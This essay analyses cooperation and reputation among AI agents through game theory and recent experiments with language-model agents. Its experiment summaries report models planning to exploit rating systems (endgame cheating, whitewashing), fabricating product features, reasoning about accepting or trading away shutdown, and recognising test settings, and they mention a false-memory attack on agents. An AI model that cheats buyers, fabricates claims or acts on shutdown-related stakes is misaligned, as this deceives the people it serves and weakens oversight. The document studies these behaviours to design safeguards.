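In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), language models and ten classic computer strategies played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another. The study varied the probability that a match would end after each round and gave the models that probability. Two cooperators earned 3 points each per round and two defectors 1, while a lone defector earned 5. Against a partner that answers one defection by defecting in every later round, a defection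 therefore gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each round that follows. Cooperation scores at least as well only if the chance of another round is at least one half.

| Chance that the match ends after a round | Can cooperation pay? | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | Yes | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | No | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Unlike OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. Over the tournament's five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies at the expense of the others. In the 75% condition, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase.

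Gemini rarely cooperated in that condition, and one of the times it did followed an arithmetic mistake. Its written reasoning gave the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33, then favored building trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as a sign that the reasoning shapes the choice.

GPT-4o mini's rise to 95.7% may be weaker evidence about its character than it seems. When matches last 1.33 rounds on average, three quarters of all moves are opening moves, and the model has few chances to retaliate against a partner that cheated it. This doesn't explain Gemini's collapse, because Gemini defected from the start. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models, and GPT-4o mini made just 194 decisions in the 75% run. The result shows that two models can respond very differently to equally short matches, but it is a poor guide to what current models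 would do.

### Organisations that outlive their members

People also reach a last job, yet firms still get careful work from staff close to retirement. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, explained this with a model of overlapping generations. An organisation continues indefinitely while its members join and leave at different times, and this induces more cooperation from members with finite lives than a one-period model would predict.

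Suppose three agents maintain the ticket company's tests, and each lasts for three jobs. They started at different times, so at any point one agent is on its first job, one on its second and one on its third. Taking care costs an agent 3 dollars and brings 2 dollars to each member of the team, including itself. Counting only the current job, an agent loses 1 dollar by taking care, although the team gains 3.

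The team adopts a rule that everyone takes care except on their last job. If the others notice anyone breaking the rule, nobody takes care again. Under this rule, two agents are careful on every job, so each member receives 4 dollars. The new agent and the halfway agent keep 1 dollar after paying for care, and the oldest keeps all 4. If the halfway agent skips care, it gains 1 dollar now but, if noticed, loses the 4 dollars it would have earned on its last job. The new agent would gain the same 1 dollar and lose 5. The halfway agent therefore keeps to the rule if the others would notice a breach at least one time in four, and the new agent does so if they would notice at least one time in five.

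The team has no last job, so cooperation doesn't unravel backward from one. The halfway agent's reward comes from younger agents, who have their own futures to protect. The example also supports a second result of Cremer's, that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. The newcomer has the most to lose, so it can be trusted with work that takes more effort to do well.

A third of the work in this team is still careless, but longer lives reduce that share. If each agent lasted thirty jobs, with a replacement every ten, the same rule would leave only one job in thirty careless. Kandori (1992) proved a more general result in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, showing that players with finite lives can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and overlaps are long enough.

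Many AI agents have no younger agent to reward or punish them for how they behave on their last job. When a coding agent starts three sub-agents for one task, for example, all three end together. Staggering their lifetimes would help only if newcomers learned what had happened before they arrived. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studies organisations in which each newcomer has the same preferences as its predecessor but did not see what happened earlier, so memory and communication become part of the problem. A new instance of the same model is much like such a newcomer.

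The economist David Kreps offered a different answer in his 1990 essay *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*. He argued that a reputation can belong to the firm itself, and that each owner in turn has a reason to protect it. Suppose the owner of a testing business plans to retire after one more job. With a clean record and a continuation probability of 0.9, the business can expect nine further jobs at a profit of 6 dollars each, so a successor would pay up to 54 dollars for it. If buyers learned of careless work and stopped hiring, the business would be worth nothing. The owner can therefore lose far more on the sale than the 3 dollars that carelessness would save.

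### Who has a future to protect?

*Dynastic Repeated Games* describes firms as placeholders for successive generations of decision-makers, so that a firm's dealings continue after any one of them leaves. With AI agents, several entities could fill the firm's role, and they last for different lengths of time and control different parts of the work.

| | What ends it | What it stands to lose | What it controls |
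|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | The end of the job | Nothing, unless it values what comes after | Each step of the work |
| Model | Retirement by its developer | The developer's sales | Habits fixed by training |
| Named agent | Closure of its account | Its record with buyers | Nothing by itself, since it is a label |
| Deployer | Going out of business | Future fees | The model, the instructions and the computing budget |

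In ordinary commerce the deployer is the best candidate. It collects the fees, may face legal claims, and can outlast thousands of instances. It also has an advantage over a human employer, who must give a retiring worker some reason to care. A deployer can instruct each instance to be thorough and pay for the computing this takes, so even a short-lived instance can do careful work without having a stake in the future.

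The arrangement works only if the deployer expects further business, buyers trace bad work back to it, and the instance does what the deployer wants. A deployer that plans to close next month has no future business to protect, like an agent on the last of its ten jobs. The developer's interest in the model is a weaker safeguard, since one careless job among millions hardly affects sales.

When only one side expects to do business again, the order of payment matters. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, showed that in every equilibrium, players who don't care about the future do what is best for them in the current round. A buyer that will never return therefore won't pay after delivery. If it pays in advance, only the subcontractor can still gain by cheating, and the subcontractor's deployer may want to prevent that to keep other customers.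 If the buyer will last but the subcontractor is about to disappear, paying after delivery is safer, but only if the buyer can recognise careless work when it arrives.

An instance may also act as if it had a future of its own, but it would need some record of past dealings or some concern for the instances that come after it. Researchers tested both conditions in 2026.

### Does memory help or hurt?

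In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents each had to rebuild programs from only the executable and its documentation. They had to run code to make progress, but shared one machine that only one agent could use at a time. Each agent had its own deadline, usually 25 minutes, and 1,000 credits to bid for machine time. Before each slot, the agents declared their bids, had the option to message each other privately, and then voted on the order. Each run had up to four of these tasks in a row.

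The agents were instructed to treat bids as the main criterion, but some models still made lasting arrangements alongside the auction, such as taking turns or repaying an earlier favour. One agent explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" when it gave up a better slot to keep a deal.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether this depended on memory by comparing agents whose memory lasted for one round of negotiation, for one task or across several tasks. Relationships between agents appeared only when memory lasted longer than one round. The figures are for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and give the share of negotiation rounds in which each behaviour appeared.

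| Behaviour | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Returning or promising favours | 18% | 0% |
| Forming a coalition | 27% | 0% |
| Staying loyal to a coalition | 6% | 0% |
| Protecting a reputation | 6% | 0% |

The zeros suggest that the agents weren't just repeating phrases about trust from their training data, since they mentioned favours and reputation only when somebody would be able to remember. Even with memory, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, two smaller and cheaper models, never showed concern for their reputations, whereas Claude Opus 5 did in 30% of rounds.

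These percentages come from language models that labelled the agents' messages and reasoning, so they measure what the agents said more directly than what they did. Kumar and colleagues also found that the relationships could break down into bidding wars late in a run. This looks like an effect of the approaching end, but they suggest that the reports the agents wrote after each task could also be a cause, because these encouraged the agents to drop any strategy that had not finished the job. The study did not establish whether the arrangements made the group more productive.

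Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Memory Curse*. They had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80, and tested seven openly available models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as players saw more past rounds. In the other 10, it stayed at 95% or above.

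The figures from *SCARCE* compare memory with no memory, and Liu and colleagues usually found that memory helped in that comparison too. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 47.4% of the time when it could see no history and 99.1% when it could see one round. Cooperation then fell to 92.1% with two rounds and 20.6% with 80. Agents need some memory to return favours, but a long memory also retains every past defection.

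The grievances in the history seem to reduce cooperation more than its length does. In a game that tests trust between players, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. Written reasoning often reduced cooperation further. In the game where it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation most, the model cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, and in 6.9% of rounds when it had to reason first.

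Training could offset the decline. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning rather than for the move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless.

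The settings differ in ways that could matter. The coding agents in *SCARCE* could explain themselves, apologise and renegotiate, and they carried forward reports they had written themselves. Liu's players couldn't talk and saw only a list of moves. Kumar and colleagues varied how long memory lasted, but they compare favours and coalitions only between runs with memory and runs without it, so their figures don't show whether conversation protects agents from the decline. A buyer can't simply copy the remedy with the invented history, because an agent that believes every partner has always behaved well will keep hiring those that cheat it. A short, accurate summary of who kept which promise might avoid both problems, but neither study tested one.

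### How models value their successors

An instance might do careful work for the sake of later instances, depending partly on whether it treats them as itself, as colleagues or as strangers. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested this in a simulated world where agents earn credits to pay for their own computing. The world resembles a future that some commentators expect, in which agents run without a human deployer. Each agent pays 10 credits a round for upkeep, and the platform shuts it down permanently if its balance falls below zero.

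The agent chose between packages that assigned credits or tasks to itself and to another agent, whose description varied. In one description, the other agent was the agent's "continuation", with a copy of everything in its context. A second used the word "fork" instead but was otherwise identical. In others, the other agent had the same or different model weights (the numbers set during training) and the same or a different history, or was a different model with similar goals. In the basic version, the other agent would never learn of the choice.

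GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as much as credits for itself, and valued credits for anyone else less. When its own survival was at stake, it mattered a lot whether the other model was called a continuation or a fork. It often accepted its own shutdown if this gave its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It was also quite willing to let its continuation be shut down in exchange for 100 credits for itself. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it acted as if it were adding its continuation's credits to its own, with little concern for which of them survived.

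A subcontractor's next instance usually has the same weights but an empty context. GPT-5.6 Sol valued such instances less than itself. On this evidence, a buyer can't count on the model to protect the prospects of whichever instance takes the next job.

GLM 5.3 behaved in much the same way, though it was somewhat reluctant to let any other agent shut down. Claude Fable 5.1 treated almost every other agent like itself. It valued their credits as highly as its own, accepted shutdown so that they could continue, and nearly always took less attractive tasks so that they could have better ones. The main exception was an agent described as spending its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down.

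Perrault and Wilder then told the models that future partners would see a history of their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous with credits and gave up more of the tasks it preferred, and GLM 5.3 became more generous toward agents that were less like it. This suggests that reputation can influence both models, but GPT-5.6 Sol became no more willing to accept its own shutdown or to prevent another agent's. Fable, which had been generous in private, changed little. In the public version, Fable refused to choose in 43 of the 48 cases where its own shutdown would have benefited its continuation, so that result rests on very few answers.

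In a third version, the models were told that they were in an evaluation that would be run many times and scored by their average credits. Copies that expect one another to reason alike could do well by cooperating, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Fable began to favour its own copies over other agents and became more willing to sacrifice a copy when this raised the total.

Perrault and Wilder warn against reading these results as evidence of fixed traits. They found that changing how the task is framed, or the role it suggests, can dramatically alter a model's behaviour, and they expect the results to have limited value for predicting conduct elsewhere. They present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of methods for future models with more stable dispositions. The world was also plainly artificial. GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its answers in the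 basic version, and in 46% when the prompt said it was in an evaluation. Dividing credits is also a different decision from skipping a test that nobody will check, and the experiment included no work that an agent could do badly.

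## Can agents that rarely meet twice keep one another honest?

On an open market, the ticket company may hire a testing agent once and never meet it again. The agent still expects more jobs, but from buyers who know nothing about the refund tests it skipped. The prospect of losing future work can keep it careful only if those buyers react to what it did to the ticket company.

### Punishment without records

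In theory, agents can react to cheating even if nobody keeps records and no agent can recognise another. Suppose 1,000 agents with different owners check one another's work. In each round, the market pairs them at random and hides their names. If both partners work carefully, each gains 10 dollars. If only one cheats, it gains 14 dollars and its partner loses 20. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

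In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Kandori studied a simple rule for agents that rarely meet twice. Each agent works carefully until a partner cheats it, and from then on it cheats everyone it meets. After the first offence, two agents cheat in the next round, about four in the round after that, and so on, until the original offender can't find an honest partner. An agent that foresees this and expects enough further rounds does better by staying honest.

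Punishment takes longer to come back to the offender in a larger population. The table applies the rule to the payoffs above, assuming that cheating spreads at its average rate.

| Agents in the market | Rounds until at least half are cheating | Continuation probability needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.94 |

Mistakes are a bigger problem than the number of agents. If each of the 1,000 agents accidentally does one careless job in 10,000, one of them will do so every ten rounds on average, and under this rule a single mistake eventually ends all cooperation. Victims may also be reluctant to pass the punishment on, because most of their next partners are still honest and cheating them speeds up a collapse that will hurt the victims too. Kandori therefore needed the extra condition that an agent loses enough by working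 carefully for a cheat.

Glenn Ellison removed that condition in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In his main version, everyone sees a public random signal, such as a lottery number, and the punishment ends when the signal takes certain values. The market then recovers from a mistake, and cooperation stays nearly complete if mistakes are rare. The signal can also make the threat of punishment just strong enough to deter a first offence. Once cheating is under way, another cheat does less further damage, so the threat no longer deters a victim, who prefers to cheat too.

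Joyee Deb, Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky proved a far more general result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (2020). It covers any game that meets a technical condition on payoffs. If players are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, even without records, messages or public signals. But the proof holds the population fixed while patience increases, and it relies on intricate strategies that strangers in a market would somehow have to agree on.

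Sugaya and Wolitzky reached a much bleaker conclusion the same year in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* They found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost disappears in a large anonymous population if an unknown number of players always cheat. An open market for AI agents is probably closer to this case, since some agents will be faulty or malicious. Agents will also come and go, and an instance that ends after one job can't respond to being cheated by refusing to cooperate with its next partner.

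Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested language models in a much smaller anonymous setting. Five copies of a model played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds to a match. Each copy saw the moves in its current match and the moves from earlier matches, which were shown without names. In some groups, the researchers told two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators", which forgive occasional defections and don't exploit the final rounds.

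Resilient cooperators affected the other three agents in the group differently depending on the model. In three reasoning models, which write out a longer chain of thought before they answer, the ordinary agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more than in groups without resilient cooperators. In two models without reasoning training, they cooperated about 10 points less. Ordinary agents played half their matches against resilient cooperators, so the increase may reflect how they responded to those partners rather than cooperation spreading through the group. The models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and were told that each match would end after ten rounds.

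### How little a record can contain

With records, agents can punish an offender without cheating innocent partners. Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Wolitzky studied very basic records in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (2020). Their players stay in the game for a random length of time, and newcomers replace those who leave. A player's record counts its own past defections but doesn't show whom it defected against or why. Players remain in good standing until they reach a set number of defections. Two players in good standing cooperate, and in any other pair both defect.

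In the market above, an agent gains 4 dollars by cheating an honest partner, so a mark must cost it more than that. But an agent also gets a mark when it refuses to work carefully for a known cheat, and doing that work would lose it 20 dollars. A mark must therefore cost less than 20 dollars. Otherwise agents would work carefully for cheats to protect their own records, and a bad record would carry no penalty.

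These two limits determine how many agents can be in good standing, provided that agents live long and rarely make mistakes. Suppose 90% are. An agent one mark away from losing its standing expects to meet nine good partners, worth 90 dollars in total, before it next meets a bad one. It would rather lose 20 dollars to a cheat than punish the cheat and lose its standing. If only two thirds are in good standing, it expects to meet two good partners, worth 20 dollars in total, and just becomes willing to punish. For an agent with a clean record, a first mark costs about 10 dollars multiplied by the share of agents in good standing, so that share has to exceed 40%.

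Cooperation of this kind is possible if

G/V < L/(V + L),

where V is each side's gain when both are careful, G is the extra gain from cheating a careful partner, and L is the loss from being careful with a cheat. Here 0.4 is less than 0.67, so it works, but with at most two thirds of agents in good standing. If L were 5 dollars instead of 20, the right-hand side would be 0.33 and the scheme would fail. The condition requires the temptation to cheat to be stronger against a cheat than against an honest partner.

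Subcontracting may not meet this condition. In the ticket company's deal, careless tests save the testing agent 3 dollars whether or not the buyer pays. A mark would have to cost the agent more than 3 dollars to keep it honest with good buyers, but less than 3 dollars to make it punish bad ones, which is impossible. The theorem covers games in which both sides have the same payoffs, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that simply counting bad jobs is too crude.

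A market can avoid the problem by letting the testing agent decline a job from a bad buyer without getting a mark on its record. Or the record can account for how the partner behaved. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky showed in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021) that records which depend on both players' actions can support a much wider range of cooperative outcomes.

Agents must also agree about who deserved punishment. When everyone keeps a private opinion of everyone else, an observer who sees one agent refuse to help another can't tell whether this is exploitation or justified punishment, so honest punishers lose their good reputations (Pires, 2025, *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*). Pires's models combine adaptive players representing people with artificial agents that follow fixed rules. In these models, artificial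 agents that cooperate with everyone also do harm, because they give the adaptive players a reason to defect.

### The private judge

Enough buyers also have to check the record. Suppose the testing agent expects nine more jobs. With a good record and careful work, it earns 6 dollars on each, or 54 dollars in total. With a bad record, it can work only for buyers who don't check, and it does careless work for them at a profit of 9 dollars a job because it has no reputation left to protect. If only a third of buyers check, it again earns 54 dollars, so the bad record costs it nothing. If careless work has a one in ten chance of ending up on the record, about 70% of buyers must check for careful work to be more profitable. If the chance is one in two, about 41% must check.

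*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a similar threshold for favours between strangers, derived by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study the evolution of cooperation. The probability of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed the cost of a favour divided by its benefit.

But checking and reporting a bad experience both take effort, and reporting mostly helps other buyers. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast addressed both problems in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), a model based on the private judges of medieval trade fairs. Their judge keeps records but has no power to seize goods or imprison anyone. A deal between the ticket company and the testing agent would go through five steps, shown here with invented fees.

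1. Query. Each side pays the judge 1 dollar to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. Trade. If both have made a query and both are clear, the agent tests carefully and the company pays. Otherwise neither has reason to expect honest dealing.
3. Complaint. A party that the other has cheated can pay 2 dollars to complain, but only if it made a query first.
4. Judgment. The judge establishes what happened. If one side was honest and the other cheated, the judge awards damages to the honest side.
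5. Payment. The cheat decides whether to pay. If it refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment and reports it to everyone who asks.

Traders query the judge because they otherwise lose the right to complain, and their partners know this. Victims complain because they expect compensation. Cheats pay it so that everyone else will keep trading with them. If the rules work as intended, nobody cheats and the judge only answers queries.

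Damages must exceed the 3 dollars the testing agent saves by being careless. They must also exceed the 2-dollar cost of a complaint, or the ticket company wouldn't file one. Suppose the judge sets damages at 4 dollars. The agent earns 5 dollars per future job after paying for a query, so it prefers to pay the damages if 5d/(1 − d) ≥ 4, or d ≥ 0.44, where d is the chance of another job with any buyer. That chance may be high even if no buyer ever comes back.

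Full compensation would be 18 dollars, the difference between what careful and careless tests are worth to the buyer. The agent would then pay only if d is at least 0.78. A larger award therefore doesn't always help, because the agent may prefer to leave the market rather than pay. If the judge recognises only half of all careless jobs, damages must exceed 6 dollars and d must be at least 0.55.

The judge could also demand bribes, for instance by threatening to report a false judgment against an honest trader. Milgrom, North and Weingast argued that the prospect of losing future fees can deter this, so the judge also has a reputation to protect. Their model also assumes that the judge can discover the truth, which was plausible when the dispute was over a bale of poor cloth but is less so when it is over how carefully somebody tested a checkout program.

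### Gossip among language models

Language models respond to a stranger's record. Jung and colleagues had their five models play single rounds against partners, each with a score from −5 to +5 that summarized its past moves. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, and the other models 37 points more often. The models reacted less when their own reputations were at stake. Telling them that their move would go on their public record raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and by only 4 points among the others.

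*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip could replace an official record. In each round of the game, a donor could pay a cost c to give a larger benefit b to a recipient. The two then switched roles and moved on to new partners they had never met. Only the recipient saw what the donor did. In the gossip version, the recipient had to publish a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every later partner could read it.

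In theory, honest gossip is enough to sustain helping if agents care enough about the future. A donor who helps loses c now, gains b in the next round, loses c in the one after, and so on. If the donor values each round at γ times the one before, this stream is worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). A donor whom everyone shuns gets nothing, so helping is worthwhile if γ ≥ c/b. Without gossip, nobody in the model helps. This doesn't contradict Kandori's result, because the proof assumes that agents react to what third parties do only through public information, which rules out a chain in which each victim stops helping others.

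| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models. When the agents knew how many rounds the game would last, these models mostly refused to cooperate even with gossip, as backward induction predicts, but some of the chat models still cooperated.

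The researchers also tested gossip by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the two.

Written gossip worked better than bare scores. Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could publish only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Even after the researchers told the models that 1 was positive, several still did worse than with gossip. Gossip can include the reason a donor refused to help, such as that the recipient was a known cheat, which a simple count of defections omits.

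The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. The agents believed that the game would go on forever, but the reported scores imply that each made only four decisions as a donor. With five runs per model, the figures for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini have standard errors of 16 to 24 points. The agents also had to gossip, and their instructions reminded them that the recipient would publish a permanent message. In the proof, recipients have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, because what they write doesn't affect their own payoff. In a real market, where a report takes effort and may provoke the other side, many would stay silent.

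### Sellers who exploit ratings

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost 4 dollars to make and sold for 8, and a poor one cost 2 and sold for 3. A seller could advertise a poor product as a good one and earn a profit of 6 dollars instead of 4. Buyers learned the quality after buying and gave a thumbs up or down.

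Before acting, sellers answered questions about their plans, which the researchers checked for five known ways to exploit a rating system.

| Way to exploit ratings | Share of sellers that planned it |
|---|---|
| Cheat in the last rounds, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Drop a bad record and start again | 63% |
| Cheat early, before any ratings are visible | 43% |
| Build a good record on cheap sales, then cheat on expensive ones | 23% |
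| Cheat before the latest bad ratings appear | 16% |

The sellers behaved much more honestly than their plans suggested. On average, 46 of 357 sales in a run, or 13%, were poor products advertised as good. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale, because the simulated buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's rating. Since a bad rating didn't reduce sales, the experiment can't show how well ratings deter cheating when buyers respond to them. It measures how often GPT-4o cheats when there is little penalty, and how readily it comes up with ways to cheat.

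Lei and colleagues then let sellers stake 8 dollars on a claim of good quality, which a buyer could win by proving the claim false. False sales fell to 14 of 462, or 3%. The payoffs don't fully explain this drop either, since a seller could have made false claims without staking money on them and still sold the products.

Stories about financial distress, rising platform fees or a price war didn't increase cheating under ratings alone. Runs with these pressures had only 7 to 10 false sales each. But the sellers could also talk to one another in those runs, so the effect of the pressure itself is unclear.

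### False, missing and vengeful ratings

Even well-meaning buyers sometimes blame a careful supplier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that a platform can apply when it sees complaints but never learns whether they are true. In their simulation, language models wrote product listings based on real catalogues and could invent attractive features. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were 63 to 80% despite instructions to be honest.

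After each round, a merchant's reputation falls by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the merchant's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The platform ignores complaints up to the threshold τ to allow for honest errors. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%, so an honest merchant normally loses nothing.

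The term λr compensates for missing complaints. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully and so complain less often about its lies. They set λ at 3.6, which makes each excess complaint count 4.6 times as much against a merchant with a perfect reputation as against one with none. A real platform would have to estimate λ, for example from random inspections.

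Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 96% under each of three established methods, 91% under a strong penalty for every complaint, and 89% when the researchers removed the threshold from their own formula.

The threshold protects large suppliers better than small ones. An honest testing agent with 200 jobs and a 5% rate of mistaken complaints has about a 4% chance of exceeding the 7.5% threshold. With 20 jobs, two complaints are enough to exceed it, and the chance is 26%. Most agents on a new market have short records, so a platform needs a wider margin for them, which also lets bad newcomers draw more complaints before they exceed the limit.

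A dishonest merchant can try to stay just below the threshold. When Yang and colleagues told models to do this, the models lied too much and lost their reputations. A perfectly calculating liar would mislead about 2% of buyers if satisfied buyers complained by mistake 5% of the time, and could mislead 12.5% if they did so 20% of the time. The method fails completely once misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

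Buyers may also withhold complaints because they fear a bad rating in return. eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other, and some sellers responded to negative ratings by leaving their own. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively. That protects honest complaints but leaves sellers with less recourse against a buyer that refuses to pay. In *Engineering Trust* (2013), Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied the alternative of hiding both ratings until each side has submitted its own. An AI marketplace could do the same, although agents that expect to meet again could still retaliate on the next job.

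Ratings that people give out of politeness or habit also mislead buyers, though less obviously. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that nearly all Airbnb listings have 4.5 to 5 stars, and evidence that much of the rise in online ratings comes from laxer standards rather than better service. A buyer can learn little from a testing agent's 4.8-star rating if every other testing agent has the same rating.

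### What an agent's record should contain

A reputation system for the open web can guard against many of these errors by storing more than an average score.

| Entry | Error it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| Every completed job, including those without a rating | Buyers mistake silence for satisfaction |
| The price and type of each job | An agent earns trust on cheap work and cheats on expensive work |
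| Who gave each rating, and that rater's own record | Partners praise each other falsely |
| The reason for a refusal to work or pay | A justified punishment looks like cheating |
| The outcome of each complaint, and whether damages were paid | An unproven accusation counts as much as a proven one |
| When the job took place and when its rating became public | An agent cheats before bad ratings appear |

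Existing standards solve only part of this problem. Google's A2A protocol gives each agent a card that describes it, but the agent's operator writes the card, and the protocol deliberately hides how the agent works. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for agent identity and reputation, attaches an agent's record to a wallet address. Hu and colleagues object that such schemes record only a name, not the model, instructions and tools behind it. A bad supplier can also return under a new name (whitewashing) or run many identities that praise one another (a Sybil attack).

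They doubt that even a complete record would discipline a language model. A bad review doesn't change the model's weights, and a note about past punishment disappears when the model's context ends. The experiment by Yang and colleagues partly supports them. When a merchant's reputation and sales fell, the model barely reduced its fabrication. It fabricated noticeably less only when the researchers added a short note after each fall, telling it to watch its score and reconsider what might have lowered it. With a version that kept this lesson in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

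A marketplace can't normally insert such a note into an agent that somebody else runs, but the agent's deployer, which loses the sales, can.

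## What changes when an agent can be replaced, copied or renamed?

A bad record hurts a deployer's sales only while buyers connect it with the agent on offer. Few people change their names, and those who do keep the same skills and habits. But an AI agent's name, model, memory and owner can each change while the rest stay the same. When the ticket company looks up a testing agent, any of the four may have changed since the agent earned its record.

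| Event | What the buyer finds | What the past record still tells it |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer puts a new model behind an old name, or wipes the agent's memory | A long record | How the deployer has behaved, but little about the current agent's skill |
| An agent returns under a new name | No record | Nothing, so the agent looks like any honest newcomer |
| One deployer runs many copies under many names | Many agents, which may praise one another | The skill of every copy, if the buyer knows that they are copies |
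| A successor takes over the business | A long record, perhaps with a new owner | What the old owner did |

### A new model behind an old name

Hu and colleagues use the term "config-swap laundering" for a deployer silently changing the model or instructions behind an established name. The change is often innocent, because cloud providers routinely update models without notice. An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that plants false memories in agents through ordinary queries and succeeds 98.2% of the time, so an outsider can alter an agent that its deployer hasn't touched.

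An average rating is slow to reflect such a change. Suppose the old model did forty jobs well and the new one fails two jobs in five. After five more jobs, the record shows 43 good jobs out of 45, or 96%, although the agent a buyer would now hire succeeds only 60% of the time. A score based on the last five jobs would show the drop, but a little bad luck can also lower it sharply.

Wiping an agent's record at every update would lead deployers to put off updates, including those that fix faults, because even an improved agent would have to start again as a newcomer. Buyers learn more from a full record that marks each change of model, instructions or memory. They can then judge the agent's skill by the jobs since the last change and its deployer's honesty by the whole record. However, somebody has to report each change, and a deployer that switched models to save money would prefer not to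 report it.

### The price of a new name

If new names are free, a deployer whose agent gets caught can start again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. The deployer then saves 3 dollars by testing carelessly and loses nothing, however many jobs lie ahead.

Charging for names restores the incentive. If a new name costs N dollars and buyers catch a careless job with probability q, each careless job costs the deployer qN dollars on average. Ignoring the chance that the agent would have stopped anyway, careful work pays if

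N ≥ 3/q.

A new name must therefore cost at least 3 dollars if buyers catch every careless job, and at least 30 dollars if they catch one in ten.

A high price for a new name deters careless work only if the deployer expects enough future business. A deployer that expects less than 30 dollars of further profit would close down instead of paying 30 dollars for another name. When buyers catch one careless job in ten, a deployer must still expect five more jobs, at 6 dollars of profit each, to have a reason to work carefully, just as it did when it couldn't change its name. Honest newcomers also pay the 30 dollars and need five jobs to earn it back, so a deployer with spare computing time for only three jobs will stay out of the market.

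### Why newcomers get worse terms

Even when a new name carries no official fee, newcomers often have to accept worse terms than established traders. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, give examples from the early internet. On eBay, new sellers might have to accept lower prices, and new buyers might have to wait for their checks to clear before the seller shipped the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the newcomer had to send a card first and hope that the established trader would send one back.

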